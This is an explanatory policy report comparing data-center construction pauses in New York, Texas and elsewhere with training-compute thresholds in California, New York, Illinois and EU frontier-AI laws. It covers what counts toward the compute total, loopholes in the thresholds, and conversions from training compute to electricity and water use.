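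Neither text properly coordinates its halt with its study. The order's pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes assessing the effects of data centers across the state. The governor's press release promised a pause of up to a year, but Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for the study. Mondaq treats July 14, 2027 as the outer limit, but if the study ran late, developers would have only the press release to rely on for the one-year limit. The legislature's moratorium would end after 12 months, but its environmental report would not be due for 18, so permits could resume six months before the findings appeared. A better clause would end the halt when the study is complete or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, and make the study due well before that date.

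Besides its moratorium, the bill sets lighter duties for smaller sites. Data centers with a peak demand of 1 megawatt or more would face efficiency goals, and those above 5 megawatts would have to meet rules on wages, apprenticeships and domestic steel. Utilities would have to put data centers of 20 megawatts or more in a separate rate class, so that other customers did not pay for serving them. Developers would also have to hold a public hearing at least three months before receiving a permit.

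The bill had not yet reached Governor Hochul on December 2, when supporters rallied for it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Hochul can stop the bill without vetoing it, because a bill that reaches the governor after the legislature has adjourned dies if it remains unsigned for 30 days (Mintz, 2026, *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor's Signature*).

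### Connection to the grid as a trigger

Texas regulates large data centers mainly through their connection to the electric grid. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires customers that need 75 megawatts or more to disclose information about their projects and accept curtailment (cuts in their supply when the grid is short of power), according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). To discourage speculative requests, the bill also set a $100,000 fee for the study that precedes a connection, as Grist's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* reported while the bill awaited the governor's signature. SB 6 remains in force and does not halt construction.

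The pause of August 2026 went further. Governor Abbott directed regulators to audit every data center seeking to connect to the main Texas grid, and no project could move forward until the audit was finished, according to Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The directive covers data centers of any size or type in the queue of the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), as National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) explains. Some accounts say the pause applies only to data centers of 75 megawatts or more, but that figure comes from a planning study for large requests, which ERCOT postponed at the same time.

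A grid trigger has gaps that a megawatt trigger does not. The directive may not reach about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or data centers that generate their own power and never connect to the grid. Many developers had already chosen to build gas plants rather than wait for a grid connection. Grist describes one plan near New Braunfels for a 1,200-megawatt plant that would supply only data centers. New York's bill closes most of the gap for self-powered sites by covering those that receive electricity, gas or water from a utility, so a data center that generates its own power would also have to get its gas and water without a utility to avoid the bill.

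The Texas directive also lacks a standard for passing the audit, though it lists the information that regulators must collect, such as power use, water use, subsidies and ownership. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* warns that two similar projects could get opposite decisions without either developer knowing why.

On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers until ERCOT audits*. Advocacy groups noticed in October that some construction permits for data centers were still going through. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications for its staff to review. A rule enforced through permits needs application forms that identify data centers, or data centers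 may still get automatic approval.

The commission resumed issuing environmental permits in November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. By then ERCOT had responses from 93 percent of the 465 projects under review. The pause on grid connections was supposed to last until the full audit was finished, and ERCOT is due to present its findings on December 10. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws.

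### Other states and the European Union

The moratorium that Maine's governor vetoed in April 2026 would have lasted 18 months (Casper, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*, 2026). New Mexico lawmakers are considering an 18-month moratorium for the session that starts in January 2027. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large projects by executive order on her first day, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the moratorium's original sponsors, fears that its new supporters will weaken the permanent rules that follow.

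Permanent rules have been harder to agree on in Illinois. The POWER Act, a 638-page bill on data centers' energy and water use, failed in the spring and stalled again in the fall. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) reports that negotiators hope to have new language by December 18. A 48-page alternative focuses on agreements between developers and the towns that host data centers. It would mainly order more studies on energy and water, the issues on which negotiators disagree most.

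The European Union requires reports from much smaller sites. Under Article 12 of its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, data centers whose installed computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts must report each year on their energy use, water use and waste heat, among other things. The first reports under the EU's common scheme were due in September 2024. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

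The EU threshold is one-fortieth of the one in S. 4214, which is reasonable because filing a report is far less of a burden than stopping construction. The EU counts only the power that computing equipment needs, while the American texts count the power that the whole facility needs. More efficient cooling therefore lets an operator fit more computers under the American thresholds but not under the EU one.

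### Writing a water trigger

None of these rules uses a quantity of water to decide which sites it covers. A drafter who wanted a water trigger could measure withdrawal (all the water a site takes in) or consumption (the part it does not return), or rely on an existing permit for taking water.

Whether a trigger measures water withdrawn or water consumed can reverse which of two data centers it catches. A data center that draws 20 megawatts around the clock gives off about 480,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a day. If it removes all of that heat by evaporating water, at about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, it consumes 720,000 liters a day. It might discharge another 240,000 liters to keep minerals from building up in the pipes, for a total withdrawal of 960,000 liters. A similar data center beside a river could pump river water through the building once, warm it by 10 degrees Celsius and return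 it. That site would withdraw about 41 million liters a day and consume almost nothing.

A trigger based on consumption suits a bill about drought, since it counts water that the local supply loses. It would miss the riverside data center, whose warm discharge could harm fish, but a trigger based on withdrawal would catch it. The study in the New York legislature's bill would cover both quantities and the water's temperature when it enters and leaves the site.

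Permits are easier to administer because the agency already has the forms and staff, but they may not apply to the data center. New York generally requires a permit for any system that can withdraw 100,000 gallons a day, or about 380,000 liters. A data center that buys water from a city does not need one, because the city's water system makes the withdrawal. Executive Order 62 directs the state to report within 12 months on whether its withdrawal rules reflect the demands of large customers such as data centers, according to Phillips Lytle. A new law could avoid the problem by counting water from every source, including a utility.

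Many new data centers cool their chips with a closed loop of liquid, which the operator fills once and tops up occasionally. The liquid carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger, and water consumption depends mostly on how the heat then leaves the building. If a cooling tower evaporates water to remove the heat, the 20-megawatt data center still consumes hundreds of thousands of liters a day. If outdoor fans blow air over radiators instead, it consumes very little. A water trigger would therefore miss most sites that combine a closed loop with this dry cooling, even if they drew hundreds of megawatts.

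A developer's promise of closed-loop cooling is incomplete unless the developer also explains how the heat leaves the building. The Texas audit collects each project's cooling method, water sources and expected water use, which should show whether it uses evaporative or dry cooling. A strict water limit can also add to the load on the grid, because dry cooling usually needs more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in hot weather.

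The liquid-cooling condition in S. 4214 identifies dense AI hardware rather than heavy water use, so it cannot replace a water trigger. A closed-loop data center with dry cooling would meet the condition despite using little water, while one with air-cooled racks would not, even if its large evaporative towers used a lot.

A data center that evaporates water only on the hottest days may use little over the year but need a great deal in August, when supplies are shortest. A limit on daily use would catch that peak, and a legislature could set the limit lower in watersheds where the state has declared a shortage.

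## Writing a trigger based on training compute

The threshold is the easiest part of a training-compute rule to write. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 operations, and the European Union uses 10^25. It is harder to say which operations count toward the total, and who is responsible for a model that several companies helped make.

### The definition three states share

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations." New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a common regulatory template.

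New York's law exists in two versions, and summaries sometimes describe the one that was replaced. The first, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had different tests and stronger duties than the second. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had agreed to revise it, and Hochul signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), in March 2026. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

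All three laws define a foundation model as one with broad training data, a general-purpose design and many possible uses. They would probably not cover a model trained only on protein structures, even if its training took 10^27 operations, although such a model might be more helpful than a chatbot to someone designing a biological weapon.

The words "integer or floating-point" close a loophole, because chips can do some AI arithmetic with whole numbers and a law that counted only floating-point operations would miss it. The EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations.

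California's SB 53 covers a developer from the start of a training run. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or "initiated the training of," a frontier model and has used, "or intends to use," enough computing power to pass the threshold. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, leaves out the words about intention. Because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, a developer halfway through its first large run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. California's wording is safer for a drafter who wants duties to begin before the model is finished.

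New York and Illinois also use SB 53's revenue test, which places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a retailer with $10 billion in sales would qualify as soon as it started a training run that it intended to take past 10^26 operations.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. SB 53 and SB 315 have no such exemption.

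The New York law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state," so it covers a developer that trains in Texas but offers the model to New Yorkers. A New York moratorium on data-center construction would not affect training in Texas.

### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The lower of the EU AI Act's two tiers covers general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission identifies them. A model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The number is only a guide. For example, a speech-transcription model that took 10^24 operations would not qualify, because it does one narrow job. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement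 on them.

The upper tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk." A model qualifies if it has "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models." Since capability is hard to judge, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets that test. The developer can try to rebut this presumption.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Large runs take months of planning, so the Commission expects developers to estimate their training compute before pre-training begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The developer can attach evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, such as actual or forecast test scores. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides.

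The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it treats safeguards as part of the developer's duty to reduce risk, not as grounds for exemption. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

Developers of models just above the threshold should find the presumption easier to rebut as the technology advances, because the Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission can designate even a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

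The state laws allow neither adjustment. They treat a general-purpose model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train as a frontier model even if it is mediocre, and exclude an excellent one that took 9 × 10^25. No official can change either result. A fixed threshold is more predictable and needs fewer staff. The EU's approach corrects more mistakes, but only if the Commission employs people who can judge a model's capabilities.

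### Disclosure and risk management, not a ban

None of the four laws bans training large models or requires developers to get a regulator's approval before a training run.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU AI Act, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25, rebuttable |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
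| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Filing with the regulator | None before training | Ownership and contact details, every two years | Ownership and contact details, every year | Notice that the model will pass the threshold |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |

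Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, giving the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits largely unsupervised, or a model that escapes human control.

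The large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages risks from its own use of the model. The company also sends the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months, so the state laws apply to some models that the public never sees.

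The company chooses what to promise in its framework. Akerman, a law firm, compares SB 315 to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. In all three states, civil penalties for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties that the states have little means to enforce.

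New York and Illinois come closest to licensing. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and neither law provides for rejecting it on the ground that the model is dangerous.

New York's 2025 version went further by prohibiting a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The 2026 replacement dropped that prohibition. Even the 2025 version restricted the release and use of models, not their training.

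The EU requires more of developers than the states do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the risks found. The developer must also secure the model and the hardware that holds it. Open-source developers are exempt from some lower-tier duties, but not if their model has systemic risk.

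### What counts toward the total

Under the state laws, developers count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The EU guidelines set a broader general rule, with examples, that developers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Computing used for | State laws | EU guidelines |
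|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training a larger model that the new one imitates | Not mentioned | Does not count |
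| Training a separate model that scores answers | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | Not mentioned | Does not count |

The most important difference between the state laws and the EU guidelines is their treatment of synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, above the threshold in all three states. If it instead spends the 4 × 10^25 operations having an existing model write practice problems and solutions for the pre-training data, it could argue that its total under the state laws is only 7 × 10^25. Under the EU guidelines, the total would still be 1.1 × 10^26.

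Reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data can be almost the same activity. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempted answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. If the developer instead saves the best answers and trains on them later, they are synthetic data. A state regulator could argue that "computing for" a training run includes preparing the data, but the statutes do not settle this. A drafter could do so by adding synthetic data to the list.

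The EU rule also counts the compute used to generate samples that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the operations for all 100 count, because it needed all of them to find the ten. The exclusion for public data is easier to exploit. On a literal reading, a developer could reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data, though its competitors could then use the data.

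### Models built from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can be nearly as capable but take far fewer operations to train, so a compute threshold could easily miss it.

The EU guidelines exclude the operations used to train the larger model but include those it uses to generate private training data for the smaller one. Suppose the larger model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, generating the private data takes 2 × 10^24, and training the smaller model takes 9 × 10^24. The smaller model's total under the EU guidelines is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. Its total under the state laws is at most the same, about a tenth of their threshold, however capable the model is.

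New York's 2025 version addressed this by covering any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for a chip rated at 10^15 operations a second and running at a third of that speed, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the example above would have qualified. The 2026 version has no such clause.

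A legislature that restored the clause would need to narrow it. The 2025 text defined distillation to include using "the output of a larger artificial intelligence model" to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The public internet now includes a great deal of AI writing, and a developer that collected it might not know which models produced it.

Developers can also merge models by combining their weights. The EU guidelines count the operations used to train each merged model, so two models of 6 × 10^24 operations produce one of 1.2 × 10^25. A state regulator might call merging a "material modification," but the statutes contain no rule for adding up two original training runs.

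### Modifying another company's model

Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. A law that treated each of them as the developer would impose duties on thousands of small firms, but a law that ignored them would miss a company that turned a harmless model into a dangerous one.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes its provider, the EU's term for the party responsible, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to exceed 2 × 10^25. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that this threshold does not apply to the original developer. The guidelines treat the model as the same one however much more that developer trains it.

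The company modifying a model often does not know how much compute the original took. If it cannot estimate this, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. In the example above, that is a sixth of the true limit. The original developer's secrecy therefore makes the rule stricter for everyone who builds on its model.

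A company that becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the upper-tier duties. The guidelines limit the documentation and copyright duties to the changes the company made, but do not limit the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ makes the rules sound milder because it says that modifiers need only document their changes.

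The ratio leaves a gap near the threshold. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and add 2 × 10^24. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification would use less than a quarter of the original compute, so the company would not normally become the provider. The Commission calls the ratio indicative, so it could decide otherwise.

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. It covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A fixed threshold is easier to apply because nobody needs to know how much compute went into the original model. But it becomes a smaller share of the original compute as models grow, and would be 3 percent for a model that took 10^27 operations.

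SB 53 has no separate test for modifications, so its scope is uncertain. Suppose a small firm downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The modified model is a frontier model because the original run counts toward its total. Whether the firm is a frontier developer depends on whether "the person has used" enough computing power. The natural reading is that only the firm's own computing counts. This reading is supported by the statute's findings, in which the legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

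Illinois left out the phrase "the person has used." Its law covers anyone who "trains" a frontier model with computing power that meets the definition, and a regulator could more easily apply that wording to the small firm. A drafter could prevent that reading by stating how much computing power a firm that modifies a model must add to be covered.

### Work split between companies

The phrase that protects small firms in California also creates a loophole. If two companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to one training run, they produce a frontier model, but neither has used 10^26 operations itself. New York and Illinois address this by defining "person" to include a joint venture or any "group of persons acting in concert." California's SB 53 does not define "person."

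Corporate groups raise a similar problem. The state laws combine the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, but do not expressly combine their computing power. One subsidiary could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another could add 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, so that neither reaches the threshold alone. A court might still count both subsidiaries' operations together, especially in New York or Illinois. A drafter could avoid the dispute by adding "together with its affiliates" to the definition of a frontier developer as well.

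In the EU, responsibility falls on whoever places the model on the market under its own name, so regulators can identify the responsible party even when many companies share the work. A company that pays another to develop a model and then releases it is responsible for that model. In a consortium, the responsible party is usually the coordinator.

Under the state laws, a company that buys a finished frontier model and offers it to the public, without having trained one itself, is also not clearly a frontier developer. New York's 2025 version transferred the large developer's duties to a buyer that acquired full rights to the model. The current state laws have no equivalent, although New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement when a model changes owners.

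### Defining the model by what it can do

A legislature could define covered models by their capabilities instead of by training compute. The EU's test for systemic risk does this in principle, as does the Sanders and Casar bill's ban on AI that matches human abilities. The case for a capability definition is that it describes the danger itself. It would cover a distilled model that was dangerous despite its small training run, and exclude a weak model produced by a wasteful run.

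SB 53 provides useful criteria for comparing definitions. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does fairly well on all of these, but a capability definition does badly on the first because the model can't be tested until it exists. Even then, experts may disagree about the results.

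Timing matters most for a law that restricts training. Under a ban on systems with dangerous capabilities, a developer cannot know exactly when to stop training, and the Sanders and Casar bill relies on a compute threshold for its interim pause. A capability test is more practical for a law about releasing models, because the developer can run the test before release.

Existing laws use both compute and capability. The EU presumes a model's capability from its training compute. The states use compute to identify the companies, then require the large ones to set their own capability thresholds and explain what they will do when a model reaches them. State legislatures therefore don't have to write technical tests into statute, but each company decides what counts as dangerous.

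### Defining the developer by spending or size

New York's 2025 version also required, as SB 1047 did, that the computing cost exceed $100 million. This test was meant to protect smaller developers, but it makes coverage depend on the price of chip time. With the illustrative chip used earlier, 10^26 operations take about 83 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $167 million and the law applies. If the price falls to $1, the same run costs about $83 million and the law no longer applies, although the model is just as capable.

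A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, joins the two tests with "or." Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a model qualifies if it took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. A model that passes the operations test therefore stays covered even if computing prices fall. But the bill would shield developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol, met its other conditions and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A broader definition in this bill therefore protects more companies, so a drafter should check the legal effects of coverage before copying it.

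New York's current law identifies large developers by revenue instead of spending, a change that narrowed the group, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Revenue is easy to check and usually appears in a company's accounts, but it is a poor guide to what the company is training. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could build one of the world's most advanced models and still avoid the heavier duties. Under the 2025 version, it would have been a large developer once it spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models.

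Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make a broader case for company-based triggers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue for regulating the largest developers as organizations, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. They say many risks depend on how a company manages its research, security and internal use of AI, not just on the properties of one model. A spending trigger would cover the start-up with no sales, and nobody would need to decide whether synthetic data counts toward a training run.

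A trigger based on AI research spending would also be hard to define. A carmaker might spend more on self-driving software than a small laboratory spends on a frontier model, and accountants would have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research. A legislature could exclude the carmaker by also requiring that the company train general-purpose models, but it would then have to define those models, and the EU's guidelines rely on a compute threshold to do so.

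## Working out what each trigger catches

Facility rules set their thresholds in megawatts and training-compute rules set theirs in operations, so a drafter has to convert one into the other to see where they overlap. The conversion takes two steps:

- Chip-hours = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)
- Electricity = chip-hours × facility power per chip

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves during training. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. Facility power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server, network and cooling.

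### The electricity behind 10^26 operations

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilization it completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts of facility power, the run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours (97,000 megawatt-hours). The table shows the same calculation for Rubin, Nvidia's current flagship chip, at two levels of numerical precision and the same 40 percent utilization.

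| | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 | 1.75 × 10^16 |
| Facility power per chip | 1.4 kW | 2.5 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 17 million | 4 million |
| Electricity | 97 GWh | 43 GWh | 10 GWh |
| Time at 20 megawatts | About 200 days | 90 days | 21 days |
| Time at 50 megawatts | 81 days | 36 days | 8 days |
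| Time at 1 gigawatt | 4 days | 43 hours | 10 hours |

The H100's speed is the most certain of these inputs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for a variant with the same peak speed. Denain and Wu wrote it for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing.

Utilization varies more. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball 2025) cites 41 percent for the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s and reports up to 54 percent in benchmarks on smaller clusters. Reinforcement learning is much less efficient, and Denain and Wu assume no more than about 20 percent for it. If half of the 10^26 operations came from reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, the run would take about 174 million chip-hours, two and a half times as many, although the number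 of operations counted under the law would be the same.

The figure of 1.4 kilowatts comes from the method in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which multiplies the chip's own power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and then by the PUE. An H100 draws 700 watts, so the total is 1.4 kilowatts in an efficient building with a PUE of 1.1. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected a cluster of 100,000 H100s to use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the run would use about 126 gigawatt-hours and take 260 days at 20 megawatts.

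NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt facility, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. That count assumes the facility uses NVIDIA's power-management system, which can fit up to 40 percent more chips into the same power budget, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. Without that system, the electricity figures for Rubin could be up to 40 percent higher.

Numerical precision makes the biggest difference. Chips run faster when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* says most of the largest training runs probably use 8-bit numbers. SB 53 and the EU AI Act count 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike. The last column is therefore probably the closest guide to a new run on new chips, though its utilization figure is the least certain.

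A megawatt threshold is a poor measure of training. Spread over a full year, the H100 run needs an average of 11 megawatts, below the 20-megawatt line in S. 4214. With Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers, the same run needs about 1.1 megawatts, or some 450 chips. Leading developers use far larger sites because they want to finish sooner. But if a safety bill relied on the 20-megawatt test alone, developers could avoid it by training more slowly. S. 4214's separate test for AI "at scale" would have to cover those developers.

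### The water behind the same run

A site that relies entirely on evaporative cooling consumes about 1.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, so it would consume about 146 million liters on the H100 run and might discharge another 49 million. The same run on Rubin chips would consume about 65 million liters at 16-bit precision and 15 million at 8-bit.

A closed loop that ends in a cooling tower consumes the same amounts, while one with dry cooling consumes almost no water. Suppose dry cooling raised the PUE from 1.1 to 1.4, the value Epoch AI assumes for data centers outside the biggest cloud companies. The H100 run would then use 124 gigawatt-hours instead of 97 and, at 20 megawatts, take about 260 days instead of 200. A town that required dry cooling would save water, and it would slow the training only if the site couldn't draw more power.

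### Five projects under both kinds of rule

The table shows how the Sanders bill, New York's order and the state training-compute laws apply to five illustrative projects. Every new building still needs a discretionary state permit, has no exemption, and is in New York unless the table lists another location.

| Project | S. 4214 | Executive Order 62 | State compute laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| New one-gigawatt AI campus | Halts construction | Pauses state permits | Cover a developer that trains a model there with more than 10^26 operations |
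| New 60-megawatt streaming and cloud site | Halts construction if one rack can take 20 kilowatts or the servers use liquid cooling | Pauses state permits | Do not apply |
| Existing data center switched to training | Applies only if the work counts as upgrading | Applies only if the work needs a new state permit | Cover the developer if the run exceeds 10^26 |
| Run above 10^26 shared between two new 45-megawatt AI campuses, one in New York and one in Pennsylvania | Halts both campuses | Does not apply | Cover the developer, counting operations at both campuses |
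| New 200-megawatt site that only serves finished models | Halts construction | Pauses state permits | Do not count inference for users |

Every rule covers the gigawatt campus. The facility rules stop it before it opens, whoever intends to use it. The compute laws let it open and then impose disclosure duties on the developer that trains there, which may not be the owner. According to Epoch AI, Oracle owns the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses it. A one-gigawatt campus could complete about 90 training runs of 10^26 operations a year on H100s, so a single campus could bring several tenants under SB 53.

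Whether a law catches the streaming site depends on whether it measures capacity or average load. SemiAnalysis puts average power use at 50 to 60 percent of capacity for cloud computing and above 80 percent for AI training. A 60-megawatt streaming site would therefore average 30 to 36 megawatts, and a 50-megawatt trigger based on average load would miss it. A training site of the same size would average about 48 megawatts and could fall on either side of that trigger. New York's order uses capacity, so it covers both sites.

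The largest gap in the facility rules is that an existing data center can be switched to training. The U.S. Senate text restricts construction and upgrading but does not limit what an existing site computes. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The site has about as much computing power as 300,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in roughly ten days, and Anthropic did not have to build anything. A compute law applies to the model being trained, regardless of who rents the chips or what the chips did before.

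The campuses in New York and Pennsylvania could together finish the shared run in about 45 days on H100s. New York's order does not cover the New York campus, whose 45 megawatts fall below its threshold, and does not apply in Pennsylvania. S. 4214 would stop both campuses because they are new, but neither facility rule would apply if they were already running. If they were new but only 15 megawatts each, the run would take about 135 days, and S. 4214 would cover them only through its at-scale test.

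Training runs shared across several sites may become more common. When Epoch AI launched its data-center database, it projected that within two years the largest training run could use as much computing power as 2.5 million H100s. Colossus 2, the most powerful site on its current list, has the computing power of about 1.1 million. If the projection holds, the largest developers will have to link several sites, and a law that assesses each building separately will count only part of each run.

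Only the facility rules cover the serving site. The site would use as much electricity in a year as 11 to 14 of the H100 runs if it operated at 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, the range Epoch AI considers typical for AI data centers. A compute law would count the site's operations only if the developer also used the chips for training, such as reinforcement learning.

### How much AI computing goes into final training runs

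A compute threshold applies to the training run that produces a model. Developers also use large amounts of computing to run experiments, train models they never release and serve customers, and the threshold does not cover most of this.

Denain and Wu estimated the share of research and development spending on computing that went to the final training runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6 percent, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The MiniMax estimate is uncertain because one family of video models accounts for a large part of it, and without that family the share would be about 12 percent.

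These percentages leave out inference. OpenAI spent a reported $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so final training runs probably made up about 7 percent of its total computing spending that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that by 2025 OpenAI was splitting its computing about evenly between R&D and inference.

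In the newest figures, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent, and at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The filing does not separate final training runs from experiments. If final runs took the same share of research spending as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, they would account for roughly 6 to 15 percent of Anthropic's total computing spending.

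All of these figures are shares of spending. Experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between tests and some jobs fail. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending, though probably still less than half.

Whether the small share matters depends on the bill's aim. SB 53 addresses dangerous models, and the final run produces the model, so excluding failed experiments weakens the law little. The small share matters more for a bill meant to slow research. Under the interim pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, a developer could keep running thousands of smaller experiments and then train quickly once the pause ended. A halt on data centers would also limit the growth of experiments, since they need the same chips as final runs.

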